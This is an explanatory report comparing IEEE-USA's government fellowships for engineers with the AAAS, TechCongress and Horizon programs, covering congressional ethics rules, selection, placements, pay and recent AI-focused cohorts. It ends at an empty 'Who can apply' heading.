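# IEEE-USA Government Fellowships Compared with the AAAS, TechCongress and Horizon Fellowships

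## How IEEE-USA places engineers in government

A government fellow works in a government office for a fixed term while an outside body or an agency pays a stipend or salary. The host office may be the personal office of a senator or representative, a congressional committee or a federal agency, and it directs the fellow's daily work. IEEE-USA, the American arm of the engineering society IEEE, has sent engineers to Washington on these terms since 1973. Its program is small. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a much larger fellowship for scientists and engineers from many fields, and two newer programs, TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship, recruit specialists in technology and AI directly.

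IEEE created IEEE-USA in 1973 to look after the careers and policy interests of its US members. Most of its money comes from an annual assessment on those members, according to the American Public Power Association. The fellowship began the same year. IEEE-USA says its founding aims were to have members make practical contributions to public policy so that the government would use technical knowledge better, to teach scientists and engineers how policy is made, and to give both them and the government a broader view of the value of working together.

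Fellows appeal to host offices because they add a staff member at no salary cost. IEEE-USA's *General Information*, a set of answers for applicants, compares finding a placement to looking for a job, except that the office only has to provide a workspace. Some offices don't want a fellow and others want a particular expertise, but IEEE-USA reports that openings have always outnumbered fellows. Jonathan Rayner, a 2016–17 fellow who worked on cybersecurity for Representative Jim Langevin, told the organization's online magazine, IEEE-USA InSight, that there was "a dearth of technical knowledge on the Hill".

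### Who may pay a fellow

Both chambers of Congress forbid private donations to congressional offices, and free labor from an outside group would seem to count as one. The *House Ethics Manual* (2022) cites a 1977 opinion in which an earlier ethics committee saw no logical difference between donated money and donated services. The same committee made an exception for internships, fellowships and similar programs, provided that they mainly educate the participant and give no undue advantage to special interests. The sponsor should therefore have no affiliation with a congressional office, and members and their staff may not raise money for a program that places fellows in their own offices. The office should also give a fellow no duties that would benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, beyond what the fellow learns.

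IEEE-USA's fellows do not quite fit the manual's definition of a fellow. In the House, a "fellow" is someone on a mid-career program who keeps drawing their usual pay from an employer, whereas an IEEE-USA fellow lives on a stipend from a society that does not employ them. The arrangement is still allowed. The manual's category of "intern" covers people whose sponsoring organization pays them, and one of its worked examples approves a "visiting fellow" whose program pays a stipend and health insurance. The fellow in that example is a foreign national, which adds restrictions, but the approval of the stipend does not seem to depend on nationality.

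Senate Rule 38 bans private subsidy, but the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* has a similar exception for programs that are mainly educational. The supervising senator decides whether a program qualifies. Rule 41, printed in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, requires an outside-paid fellow who works full-time for more than 90 days in a calendar year to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. It also requires the supervisor of any fellow who stays longer than four weeks to file public reports of who pays the fellow and how much, at the start, every quarter and at the end.

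IEEE-USA describes the year as a learning experience for the fellow but "more importantly" as a chance to pass knowledge on to policymakers. That is slightly at odds with the educational test, because the ethics rules, read strictly, put the fellow's learning first. Half a century of placements suggests that offices have not found the test hard to meet.

Some press reports give a different legal basis for outside pay. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, an article about the organization behind the Horizon Fellowship, attributed such pay in both Congress and the administration to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The Act supports this claim only for the administration. It provides for temporary assignments between federal agencies and states, universities and certain nonprofits. Its definition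 of a federal agency, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, includes executive agencies, military departments, the courts and a few legislative bodies such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but no House or Senate offices. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but it would be a stretch to count a senator's personal office as one. Outside pay for congressional fellows rests on the chambers' own ethics rules.

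Even in the executive branch, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 is a poor fit for IEEE-USA's fellowships. Under OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* guidance, an agency may pay all, some or none of the cost of an assignment, so outside funding is possible. But the person must already have worked for the sending organization for at least 90 days in a career position, and IEEE-USA's fellows are not IEEE employees. IEEE-USA's public description of the State Department fellowship doesn't name its legal authority, which is probably not the 1970 Act.

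### From application to host office

An engineer who wants to spend a year in Congress applies directly to IEEE-USA, whose fellowship applicants often confuse with the one AAAS runs. Applicants must be US citizens and IEEE members in good standing. A 2024 version of IEEE-USA's *General Information* also required five years of full-time professional work, excluding graduate research, and a master's degree or doctorate, though the selectors could waive the degree in exceptional cases. The selectors considered education, work history, public service, communication skills and volunteering within IEEE. Volunteering within IEEE has no obvious bearing on a person's usefulness to a senator, and was probably included because the program belongs to its members.

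The Government Fellows Committee selects the fellows. It has six volunteers who know Washington and the legislative process, at least three of them former fellows. The president of IEEE-USA appoints members for three-year terms, and a recent committee included Rayner and Yan Zheng, both 2016–17 fellows. The committee reads the written applications and picks three to five finalists for each place. IEEE-USA flies the finalists to Washington for interviews, which it will not reschedule. The committee then recommends fellows to the IEEE-USA board, and offers go out as soon as the board approves.

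In early September, the new fellow attends a two-week orientation that AAAS runs for fellows from its partner societies. It covers the legislative process, the federal budget, current issues in science policy and the openings AAAS knows about. IEEE-USA pays for the orientation separately from the stipend.

After orientation, fellows visit offices that interest them, interview with those that want help and choose among the offers. *A New Focus on Climate*, an AAAS interview with Daniel Becerra, who worked on energy and climate for Senator Jeff Merkley in 2018–19, presents this search as a particularly stressful part of the fellowship. In a statement issued under its then president, Karen Pedersen, IEEE-USA said that it has no part in assignments, gives fellows no management direction and has only minimal contact with them during the year. Fellows must send it periodic reports meant to educate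 other engineers. IEEE-USA's distance from the fellows helps the program comply with the rule against duties that benefit a sponsor, but it also means that IEEE-USA cannot steer engineers towards the committees where their knowledge would be most useful.

The fellowship runs from September 1 to August 31. Fellows work full-time and on site, with assignments like those of a legislative assistant. IEEE-USA may agree to extend a fellowship at the host's request, but it provides no additional money. It adjusts the stipend if a fellowship lasts less than the full year.

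A congressional fellow receives $95,000 plus a $5,000 relocation allowance. Neither IEEE-USA nor Congress provides health insurance or other benefits, so the $100,000 is worth less than an equal salary with benefits. IEEE-USA notes that many employers keep paying benefits during the year because they value the Washington experience. This may close the gap for an engineer on leave from a large company or a university, but someone between jobs has to buy insurance. The practice is slightly at odds with the program's ethics policy, which bars fellows from earning outside income or continuing to work for a previous employer, and requires them to be free of that employer's influence. An employer that pays for a fellow's health insurance and expects the fellow to return keeps some influence over them.

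### The electric grid fellowship

IEEE-USA does not recruit its general congressional fellows for particular technical fields, reasoning that members of Congress want breadth and general knowledge as well as specific expertise. At least one fellow's experience supports this. A software engineer who served on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations under Senator Carl Levin wrote in IEEE-USA InSight that he spent about 10 percent of his time using his software skills and 80 percent on legal and investigative work.

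The Congressional Electric Grid Policy Fellowship, which IEEE-USA introduced for 2026, differs from the general program in its placements and terms. It places people with relevant expertise in offices and on committees already working on grid policy, including ways to keep electricity affordable and reliable. Fellows may get a separate energy orientation instead of the AAAS one. People who aren't IEEE members can apply, then join for roughly $100 when they accept the offer. The American Public Power Association reported that the stipend ranges from $100,000 for a new PhD to $200,000 for someone with experience.

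The top of that range is more than double the general stipend, most likely because $95,000 without insurance does not draw experienced power engineers out of their jobs. The Senate Ethics Committee requires a personal financial disclosure from any fellow who works more than 60 days and earns at or above a set rate, which was $150,160 in 2025. A senior grid fellow in the Senate could reach that rate, though an ordinary IEEE-USA fellow earns well below it.

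Recruitment for 2026–27 ran late. The IEEE Foundation's *IEEE-USA Government Fellows Program Builds Critical Connections Between Technologists and U.S. Policymakers* listed a closing date of December 8, 2025. The date was then January 9, 2026 on the program's own page, and then February 23 in a job listing that featured the grid fellowship. The later dates may mean that few people had applied, though a new track would also need time to become known.

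### The State Department and USAID places

IEEE-USA also offers a place at the State Department. It grew out of a 1999 report by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. The report concluded that the department needed to understand how technology affects political and economic developments. The department's science adviser then asked IEEE-USA and other societies for help, according to IEEE-USA. Placement works differently than in Congress, with the chosen engineer spending a week in Washington in mid-April meeting offices and the adviser's staff making one-to-one introductions. The fellow must also obtain a security clearance or lose the place and return the stipend. A past fellow named Hause told IEEE-USA InSight that in late 2013 he took part in the department's first bilateral talks with Russia about cyberspace.

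The State Department track was still open to applicants for 2026–27, but IEEE-USA lists no fellow there for 2025–26. ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, had a fellow, Reece Lumsden, at the department in late 2025, so the gap in IEEE-USA's list probably has more to do with its own applicants, budget or clearances than with a change in department policy.

In late 2024 IEEE-USA was also taking applications for a third track, a 2025–26 fellowship at the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The Trump administration shut USAID down in mid-2025, before a fellow could have started in September, and IEEE-USA dropped the track from its next round.

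### Size, and work on AI

IEEE-USA lists two fellows for 2025–26, Jenny Blessing and Joe Kujawski, both in Congress. Its page inviting applications for 2026–27 lists no fellows for that year, so it is unclear who started in September 2026 and whether the first grid fellow was among them.

IEEE-USA says the program has had more than 150 fellows since 1973, while the IEEE Foundation, which raises money for it, says more than 170. Both figures are loose minimums. One application round earlier, IEEE-USA had said more than 140, and a program with two fellows in a year would not have added ten between rounds. Either total averages about three fellows a year, so the 2025–26 cohort of two is small even for this program. The foundation says expansion depends on donors.

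There is no record of recent IEEE-USA fellows working on AI. The program page lists Blessing's and Kujawski's names and titles but not their host offices or subjects, and neither they nor their offices appear to have published an account of the year. The 2023–24 fellows were Lindsay DeMarchi, an astronomer concerned with light pollution and the sustainability of outer space, and Adam Navara, a bioengineer interested in health care. Their IEEE-USA biographies do not mention AI. This is weak evidence that they did no AI work, since the biographies describe the fellows' backgrounds and interests more than the work their offices later gave them. A legislative assistant with a technical background in 2025 or 2026 may well have handled AI bills without anyone writing about it.

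Fellows have mostly described work in energy and cybersecurity. The most concrete example is a 2020–21 fellow who was closely involved in writing provisions for the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office. He wrote in IEEE-USA InSight that these provisions fill 10 of the 170 pages on energy in the infrastructure law that followed.

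## The case for sending scientists through their societies

IEEE-USA is one of roughly 30 professional societies that send members to Washington and train them alongside AAAS fellows. These programs share the view that the government lacks scientific expertise. The American Physical Society's argument, as McNamara (2026) reports in *Monmouth College's Fasano to Serve as a Congressional Science Fellow in D.C.*, is that very few members of Congress hold a degree in science, although many of their decisions call for reliable scientific knowledge.

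The societies' remedy is to send people from many fields. The fellowships aim to engage scientists and engineers "from a broad range of disciplines, backgrounds and career stages", according to the U.S. Department of State's *AAAS Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Program*. A congressional aide usually covers several subjects, so an office may benefit more from someone who can weigh evidence on all of them than from an expert in one. Three agronomy, crop and soil science societies chose Thomas Badon for 2025–26, and he took on agriculture, energy and public lands for Senator Michael Bennet, according to Science Societies' *New Congressional Science Fellow begins work in DC* (2025). Ali Nouri, a 2008–09 congressional fellow who later worked in the White House, said in AAAS's *Sep Oct 2023 Fellowship Focus* (2023) that the fellowship let him apply "the science and evidence-based thinking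 I had learned in academia" to policy.

The fellowships are also meant to benefit science. The American Geosciences Institute's *Fellowships* page describes fellows as brokers of scientific knowledge who also learn how Congress makes law and can share that with their colleagues. A professor who goes home after a year would do more to spread that understanding among scientists than a specialist who moves to Washington permanently.

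Most of the evidence for this view comes from fellows and their sponsors, who have reason to think well of the programs. They also assume, without testing it, that skill in weighing evidence carries over from one field to another. Demand from host offices is a little more persuasive. Kiri Wagstaff (2026), in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, counted about 90 openings for 36 AAAS congressional fellows. But offices don't pay the fellows' salaries, so an opening shows only that an office thinks a fellow is worth the space and supervision.

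### The two roles of AAAS

AAAS runs its own fellowships and also provides an orientation and a network for partner societies, which choose and pay their own fellows. According to the American Geophysical Union's (AGU) *Review Process* page, AAAS coordinates the program, while AGU selects, sponsors and supports its own fellow. AGU's selection committee, which includes former fellows, stays involved during the year to improve the fellow's experience. IEEE-USA has much less contact with its fellows.

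After the two-week orientation, AGU's fellow interviews with congressional offices and accepts an offer, as IEEE-USA's fellows do. Past AGU fellows have done every kind of work permanent staff do, from helping to prepare major parts of authorization bills to writing press releases.

Applicants can easily confuse the two roles. IEEE-USA fellows apply separately and join the AAAS group for training in September, but a reader could reasonably conclude that one application to AAAS covers every society. In a social media post, AAAS (2025) called Swati Narasimhan part of its own 2025–26 class, although the Materials Research Society and Optica, a society for optics, support her fellowship.

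The overlap also makes AAAS's totals hard to interpret, because they include fellows whom other societies pay. AAAS counted 38 fellows in Congress for 2025–26. It has about 30 partner societies, and many of them send one person a year, so the societies probably paid for more of those 38 than AAAS did.

### Growth, and the drop in 2025

The AAAS program began in 1973, the same year as IEEE-USA's, with seven fellows in congressional offices, according to AAAS's *Program History*. It now places fellows in all three branches of government. The judicial placement is at the Federal Judicial Center, where a fellow helps develop training for federal judges. AAAS takes scientists with doctorates and highly experienced engineers with master's degrees. IEEE-USA is less strict, since its selectors can waive the degree requirement.

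Most AAAS fellows work in federal agencies, where IEEE-USA places few fellows. The National Science Foundation has hosted AAAS fellows in offices as different as computing infrastructure and graduate education. Many of its recent fellows stayed for two years.

The AAAS fellowship class hardly changed in size for four years, then shrank by almost half. It had 284 fellows in 2021–22, according to ASU News' *7 ASU graduate alumni earn placements in prestigious science policy program* (2021), and a record 300 in 2022–23, according to AAAS's *STPF ushers in 50th anniversary with its largest fellowship class* (2022). There were 276 in 2023–24 and 281 in 2024–25. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2025) lists 148 for 2025–26: 102 in the executive branch, 38 in Congress, one at the Federal Judicial Center, one on a separate Roger Revelle fellowship and six outside the federal government.

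Nearly all of the loss seems to have been in the agencies. If Wagstaff's figure of 36 congressional fellows is for her own year, 2023–24, about 240 fellows worked outside Congress that year, more than twice the number in 2025–26. The congressional group did not shrink. Some of the drop may be temporary, since AAAS notes that class size fluctuates in the first few months while fellows wait for security clearances, but clearance delays are unlikely to explain a loss of more than a hundred people.

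Federal cuts are the most likely cause. NSF lost over 30 percent of its staff in the first full year of the second Trump administration, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lost around 20 percent, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026). The Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science* counted 10,109 federal employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, math and health who left between December 2024 and the end of 2025. Neither source mentions the fellowships. But AAAS's *Mar-Apr 2025* (2025) newsletter reported that the program's director, Rashada Alexander, wrote early in 2025 that changes in the government were affecting both current fellows and the incoming cohort.

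The program's budget suggests why agency placements would be vulnerable. AAAS's *Who We Are* page gives an annual budget of just over $16 million for more than 250 fellows and a staff of 20. Even if it all went to stipends, each fellow would get only about $64,000, well below IEEE-USA's $95,000. Host agencies and other sponsors presumably pay much of the cost separately, and an agency that is cutting its own staff has little reason to keep paying for fellows. A society that draws on dues or an endowment can continue to fund them. The American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy even placed its first fellow in 2025, according to AAAS's *Jan-Mar 2026* (2026) newsletter.

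AAAS does not appear to have published a class size for 2026–27. Its *STPF Program Managers* (2026) page still lists a wide range of agencies for that year, including NSF, NIH, NASA and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, but it does not list USAID.

The six fellows outside government belong to a pilot, the Pathways to Policy Fellowship, which places scientists in nonprofits, think tanks and companies. AAAS was looking for private partners for a pilot by mid-2025, according to its *May-June 2025* (2025) newsletter, and opened Pathways to applicants for 2026–27. Pathways gives scientists policy experience when agencies have fewer places, but it does not serve the program's original purpose of putting scientific advice inside a government office.

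### The AI cohorts

Some AAAS fellows were interested in AI before the program recruited anyone to work on it. A few of them founded the AAAS STPF AI Policy Affinity Group in 2022 to run workshops, talks and agency tours. The group's leaders have held placements at NSF, NIH, the Department of Energy and the Department of Veterans Affairs.

In 2023 AAAS began recruiting AI specialists for Congress. It organized a "rapid response" cohort in two months, with money from technology companies, and chose six fellows from more than 130 applicants. Wagstaff, who had worked on machine learning for space exploration at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, interviewed on August 15, received an offer on August 18 and flew to Washington on August 30. The other five included university computer scientists, a researcher from the Centre for the Governance of AI and a former State Department employee who had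 also worked at Microsoft and Meta.

Wagstaff spent the year with Senator Mark Kelly. She analyzed AI bills, trained his staff to use AI and developed ideas for new legislation. She also worked on NASA, commercial space and aviation. One of her projects became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which Kelly and Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2024. It would have had the Commerce Department develop a national strategy and run a public campaign to teach consumers what AI can and cannot do. The bill did not become law in that Congress, which by Wagstaff's account passed pilot programs, prizes and research measures on AI but did not regulate it. A version that combined the bill with another AI education bill followed in May 2025.

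The 2024–25 cohort included Dan Turner-Evans, a neuroscientist with a doctorate in applied physics. UC Santa Cruz (2024) reported that he would work for the majority on the Senate Appropriations Subcommittee on Energy and Water Development, covering energy technology and the use of AI in the subcommittee's areas. According to its *Nov-Dec 2024* (2024) newsletter, AAAS was asking former fellows what its next rapid response cohort should focus on, so it may have been considering a change of subject.

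AAAS continued its AI fellowships in 2025–26, choosing six fellows from more than 230 candidates, according to an article for the University of Texas at San Antonio (Wood, 2025). One was Guenevere Chen, an electrical engineer at the university who works on protecting AI systems from cyberattacks. Her interviewers included lawyers, former fellows, research scientists and corporate technology chiefs. She went to Senator Amy Klobuchar's office and plans to use the experience to develop new courses when she returns, the kind of benefit to science that the societies hope for.

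The number of candidates had grown by about three quarters in two years, but the number of places had not changed. Wagstaff's count of openings suggests that offices wanted more fellows too, though not necessarily AI specialists. AAAS seems to lack the money for more places.

For 2026–27, AAAS renamed the group the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI and let people apply through the main fellowship application. AAAS also wanted nominees from industry, according to Vanderbilt University's notice *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). These changes make the cohort look more like a regular part of the program than an emergency measure. AAAS does not appear to have announced how many AI fellows started in September 2026 or where they work.

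### Fellowships at other societies

Most partner societies run programs about as small as IEEE-USA's. ASME had one fellow in Congress at a time in 2025, besides its fellow at the State Department. Joel Berry, an ASME fellow, handled AI, quantum technology and space for Senator Kelly. Berry's successor, Matthew Trone, has a doctorate in biomedical engineering. Kelly's office had earlier given AI work to Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher. Its later choice of Berry could mean that a good engineer can learn the subject quickly enough to be useful, or that the office gave the work to whichever technical person it had.

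The American Mathematical Society's *AMS Congressional Fellowship* has one place a year and requires a doctorate. The fellow receives a stipend and allowances for relocation and professional travel, and can work on any area that needs scientific or technical input. The Materials Research Society and Optica jointly fund Narasimhan's fellowship, and she works on energy and natural resources for Senator John Hickenlooper. Neither fellowship is specific to AI.

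The American Nuclear Society is more focused on its own field. Its *ANS names 2026 Congressional Fellows* (2025) lists two fellows for 2026, who were to start in January instead of September. Applicants need a doctorate or relevant work experience. Benjamin Kasper, who has a master's degree in nuclear engineering, qualified only after serving in the Navy, including three years on a nuclear submarine. The other fellow, Alyssa Hayes, was a doctoral candidate in nuclear engineering.

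The society says the fellows help it meet its "strategic goal of enhancing nuclear policy". Hayes said she wanted legislation that would support President Trump's nuclear executive orders and help companies get to market without sacrificing safety culture. Congress's ethics rules allow outside-paid fellows only if the program gives no undue advantage to special interests. A fellow with Hayes's aims comes closer to that limit than one without a policy agenda. The societies' case for neutral scientific judgment is weaker when a society also promotes an industry.

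## The case for recruiting technology and AI specialists

The founders of TechCongress and Horizon set out to fix what they see as a government shortage of people who understand fast-moving technology, a narrower problem than the one the professional societies describe. They believe a program built to recruit these people can find, train and place them faster than one open to every field of science.

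Travis Moore founded TechCongress after six years on the staff of a Democratic House member. He said in Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) that complicated technology questions kept coming up and experts were hard to find. In Lawfare's *Solving the Tech Deficit on Capitol Hill*, he pointed to Mark Zuckerberg's testimony before Congress in April 2018, when some senior members did not seem to understand how Facebook made money.

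In 2019, Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, was recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy were risky to hire, and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He knew of very few programs that could prepare the technical candidates for policy work. His account helps explain why the shortage persists even when technical people want the work.

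AAAS's degree requirements left a good machine learning engineer with only a bachelor's degree few ways into government. This may explain Zwetsloot's slightly surprising complaint about the lack of programs, made when the AAAS fellowships were already decades old.

Both founders see fellowships as a stopgap. Moore says expertise "needs to live in-house", and Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowship programs are too small to meet the need and that government should have this capacity permanently.

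### TechCongress

Moore started TechCongress in 2015, and its first fellows arrived in early 2016. He modeled it on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellows program, which brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. TechCongress has since placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress, according to *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (Khan, 2026).

TechCongress has placed fellows outside Congress only once. In 2024 it advertised a one-time AI Safety Fellowship at federal agencies, which paid $190,000 and was meant to show them that AI specialists were worth hiring. It had tried the same approach in 2020 with a one-time fellowship that helped Congress work remotely during the pandemic, after which the House created and funded its own digital service. TechCongress counts that as a success, though Moore had said in *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls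 of Congress* (Bannan, 2021) that everyone in Congress already agreed such a service should exist. The fellowship may have sped up a change that was coming anyway.

Applicants to the regular program write two essays and a technology policy memo. Reviewers first read the applications without names or photos, then hold interviews of 20 and 45 minutes and check references. The process takes eight to ten weeks, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Technical ability is only one criterion. Moore told Bannan that fellows must also be able to explain to a member of Congress, in plain terms, how a cell phone stores and receives data. TechCongress allows applicants to use AI, but Khan, who manages its outreach, warned that heavy use makes it hard for reviewers to judge an applicant's potential.

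TechCongress fellows begin in January with three weeks of orientation, a week longer than AAAS's. They learn legislative procedure, practice writing memos, and visit universities, civil society groups and technology companies to hear different views on technology policy. Unlike IEEE-USA, which plays no part in assignments, TechCongress then sets up meetings with offices and holds a launch event on Capitol Hill where fellows can meet staff from possible hosts. The fellow and the office still make the final choice, and the result can be unexpected. Victoria Houed, who applied in 2019, told Roll Call that she had hoped to work on consumer protection but ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House.

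TechCongress (2025) had placed 14 fellows that year and aimed to recruit 20 for 2026. TechCongress (2026) welcomed only 16 in January and had placed 15 by April. It does not appear to have explained the shortfall or what happened to the sixteenth fellow. Limited funding or a shortage of suitable applicants could explain the smaller class, but weak demand from offices probably does not, because TechCongress chose the class before placement began.

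The 15 fellows in the 2026 class went to ten personal offices and five committees, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026). TechCongress tries to divide each class equally between the parties. Eight of the 2026 fellows work for Democrats and six for Republicans, and one is helping the House Appropriations Committee modernize its procedures.

Some of these placements match the fellow's expertise closely. Daniel Reichert, who designed cryptographic systems at LinkedIn, works on data privacy and cybersecurity for Senator Ron Wyden. Others are broader and look much like an AAAS placement. Stephen Duraiswamy covers science, space, cybersecurity, energy, the environment, financial services, trade and education for Representative Matt Van Epps. Even when a program recruits specialists, a personal office with few staff may still need a generalist.

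### A wider definition of a technologist

In its first few years, TechCongress looked for people with degrees or experience in science, technology, engineering or math. Khan says it widened its criteria as technology policy began to affect subjects such as housing and health care. Its fellows have since included journalists, geneticists, public health researchers and economists, and in 2025 it took its first climate technology fellow, Shourya Jain.

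For 2026 TechCongress invited applicants from four new fields: climate, digital service delivery, space and criminal justice. These yielded at least two fellows, one in climate and one in government innovation. In June 2026 it announced three focus areas for the 2027 class:

- Climate and energy, including electricity transmission, the power grid, batteries and permits for new infrastructure.
- Government innovation, including civil service hiring and the online delivery of benefits such as Medicaid and food assistance.
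- Science, research and innovation, including how the government funds research, clinical trials and changes at the Food and Drug Administration.

Space and criminal justice are no longer on the list. TechCongress hopes for only one or two fellows from the three areas combined, so most of the class should still be technologists in the older sense.

Even so, the new areas make TechCongress's fellowship more like those of the societies. An expert on clinical trials or the National Institutes of Health could also apply to AAAS, and a grid expert could apply for IEEE-USA's new fellowship. Khan reports that offices were eager for people with unusual mixes of experience. If so, Congress also needs people who know how a field works in practice, which is part of the societies' argument.

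### The Horizon Fellowship

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit founded in 2022 to bring experts in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies into government. It grew out of a fellowship that Zwetsloot ran under the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. That fellowship's first class had 15 people. Horizon places fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It does not consider think tank placements inferior to government ones, and fellows can spend one year at a think tank and another in government, in either order.

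Horizon is now larger than TechCongress. It had 27 fellows in 2025 and planned to train and place 35 in 2026, its largest class. Horizon's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a job advertisement from January, said that Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and that staff capacity was the main obstacle to further growth. AAAS, by contrast, seems to lack the money for more AI fellows.

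Selection for the 2027 class involves written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short work test, for which Horizon pays applicants. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, which reproduces Horizon's call for applicants, describes what follows:

1. From January to March, fellows train remotely and part-time, so they can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practice policy analysis and memo writing, then meet in Washington for a weekend with people who work in the field.
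2. In April and May, they decide which host organizations to approach. Horizon provides introductions, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews.
3. They start full-time work, usually in the summer. The host organization directs the work and Horizon pays the salary.

A first term lasts 12 months, or six for junior fellows, and Horizon may renew it once. Fellows apply to work in the executive branch, Congress or a think tank, but junior fellows can go only to think tanks. Junior fellows are therefore not government fellows in the usual sense, and Horizon sends fewer people into government than its class size suggests.

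Horizon's training addresses Zwetsloot's hiring problem directly, because a host can interview someone who already knows how to write a policy memo. Horizon says it matches nearly all of its fellows and that most get several offers. This is good evidence that hosts want the fellows, but weaker evidence that they want technical knowledge in particular, since hosts pay no salary for them or for the societies' fellows. When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked for highlights of the first year, Zwetsloot mentioned a fellow who had helped run the government's free COVID test and mask program. That was useful work in a new office that might have struggled to find staff, but it did not obviously require an expert in emerging technology.

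Horizon also launched a part-time Career Accelerator in 2025 to reach people whom a fellowship cannot. The program offers mentoring and grants of up to $100,000 to people seeking jobs in AI policy. It served more than 60 participants in its first two groups, and Horizon planned to expand it to at least 100 a year.

### The AI Rapid Response Fellowship

In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security and a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, on AI in defense and intelligence. The government had been debating how to respond to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose abilities had alarmed the Treasury secretary. Horizon launched the AI Rapid Response Fellowship later that month.

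The directives gave agencies a lot of technical work. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* lists the main assignments. Under the executive order, the Treasury Department must set up a clearinghouse that works with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find software vulnerabilities and decide which to fix first. Treasury also co-leads a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers to share models with the government before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to fall under the framework. The memorandum calls for the Department of War to review its rules on autonomous weapons and to help plan how national security agencies will get enough computing power.

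Many of the offices responsible are short of staff. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps lead the classified test, had lost about a third of its staff in a year. Some agencies with important roles had only a handful of full-time employees working on AI, so one more expert could make a real difference. But a few fellows would not make up for the loss of a third of an agency, and government staff losses caused part of the shortage. Horizon also has an interest in describing the shortage as urgent, because it recruits fellows to help fill it.

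The new AI Rapid Response Fellowship differs from Horizon's main program mostly in whom it seeks. The main program helps people move into policy for the first time, while the new fellowship is for people who can be useful in an executive branch office from their first day. Horizon encourages former government employees to apply. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists cybersecurity, machine learning, biosecurity and the study of China among the relevant backgrounds. Applicants must be US citizens, and Horizon prefers those who have or have had a security clearance. Placements are full-time and last one year (fundsforNGOs, *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)*, 2026).

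An emphasis on immediate usefulness would be hard to reconcile with congressional rules, which require a fellowship to mainly educate the fellow. TechCongress, which works under those rules, defines success more by what fellows learn than by what they produce. Horizon's rapid response fellows go only to the executive branch, so the rules do not apply to them.

Horizon does not appear to have announced how many people it has placed through the AI Rapid Response Fellowship. Applications closed on July 22, 2026. Clearances for intelligence work can take a year or more, so some of those selected may still have been waiting for theirs in December.

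The evidence that specialist programs are faster is mixed. Horizon opened applications within weeks of the directives, but in its main program, someone who applied by the August 2026 deadline would normally start work in the summer of 2027. A TechCongress applicant waits from June until about February or March. AAAS, a general program, organized its first AI cohort in two months in 2023. Speed seems to depend less on whether a program is specialized than on whether it recruits people who need little preparation and how quickly a funder will pay.

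The government has started recruiting specialists itself. US Tech Force, a program of the Office of Personnel Management, is seeking about 1,000 technologists for temporary federal jobs, and the executive order directs it to expand cybersecurity hiring. If it fills even a quarter of those jobs, it will bring in far more people than Horizon and TechCongress combined place in a year.

### Pay

Not all of the specialist programs pay more than the societies. The table compares their advertised rates with the rate for IEEE-USA's general congressional fellowship. The figures are for 2027, except those for IEEE-USA and the AI Rapid Response Fellowship.

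| Program and level | Usual experience | Annual rate | Help with insurance or benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-USA, general | 5 years and a master's degree | $95,000 | None |
| TechCongress, early-career | 2–6 years, including graduate study | $78,000 | Up to $425 a month |
| TechCongress, mid-career | 8 years or more, including graduate study | $100,600 | Up to $425 a month |
| Horizon, junior | Under 3 years | $78,000 | $17,000 |
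| Horizon, fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | $17,000 |
| Horizon, senior | 12 years or more | $190,000 or more | $17,000 |
| AI Rapid Response, fellow | 2–6 years or more | $170,000–$200,000 or more | Additional stipend |
| AI Rapid Response, senior | 10–15 years or more | From $250,000 | Additional stipend |

TechCongress (2026) offers mid-career fellows up to about $110,000, including an insurance supplement and help with moving and housing, which is close to the $100,000 that IEEE-USA pays. Its early-career fellows serve from January to October, so they receive about $65,000, plus a little more if they take a two-week extension. A Horizon junior fellow gets about $39,000 in salary for a six-month term.

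Horizon's middle level pays much better than either. In 2023 most of its fellows had a base salary of $105,000, and Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that if a fellowship pays too much, it attracts people who would not accept a government salary afterwards. The current rates are hard to reconcile with that concern. A senior rapid response fellow on $250,000 would probably have to take a large pay cut to stay in the same office as a permanent employee. Horizon may have decided that experienced AI and security specialists won't come for less, or that a year of their help is worth paying for even if they leave.

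### Who can apply

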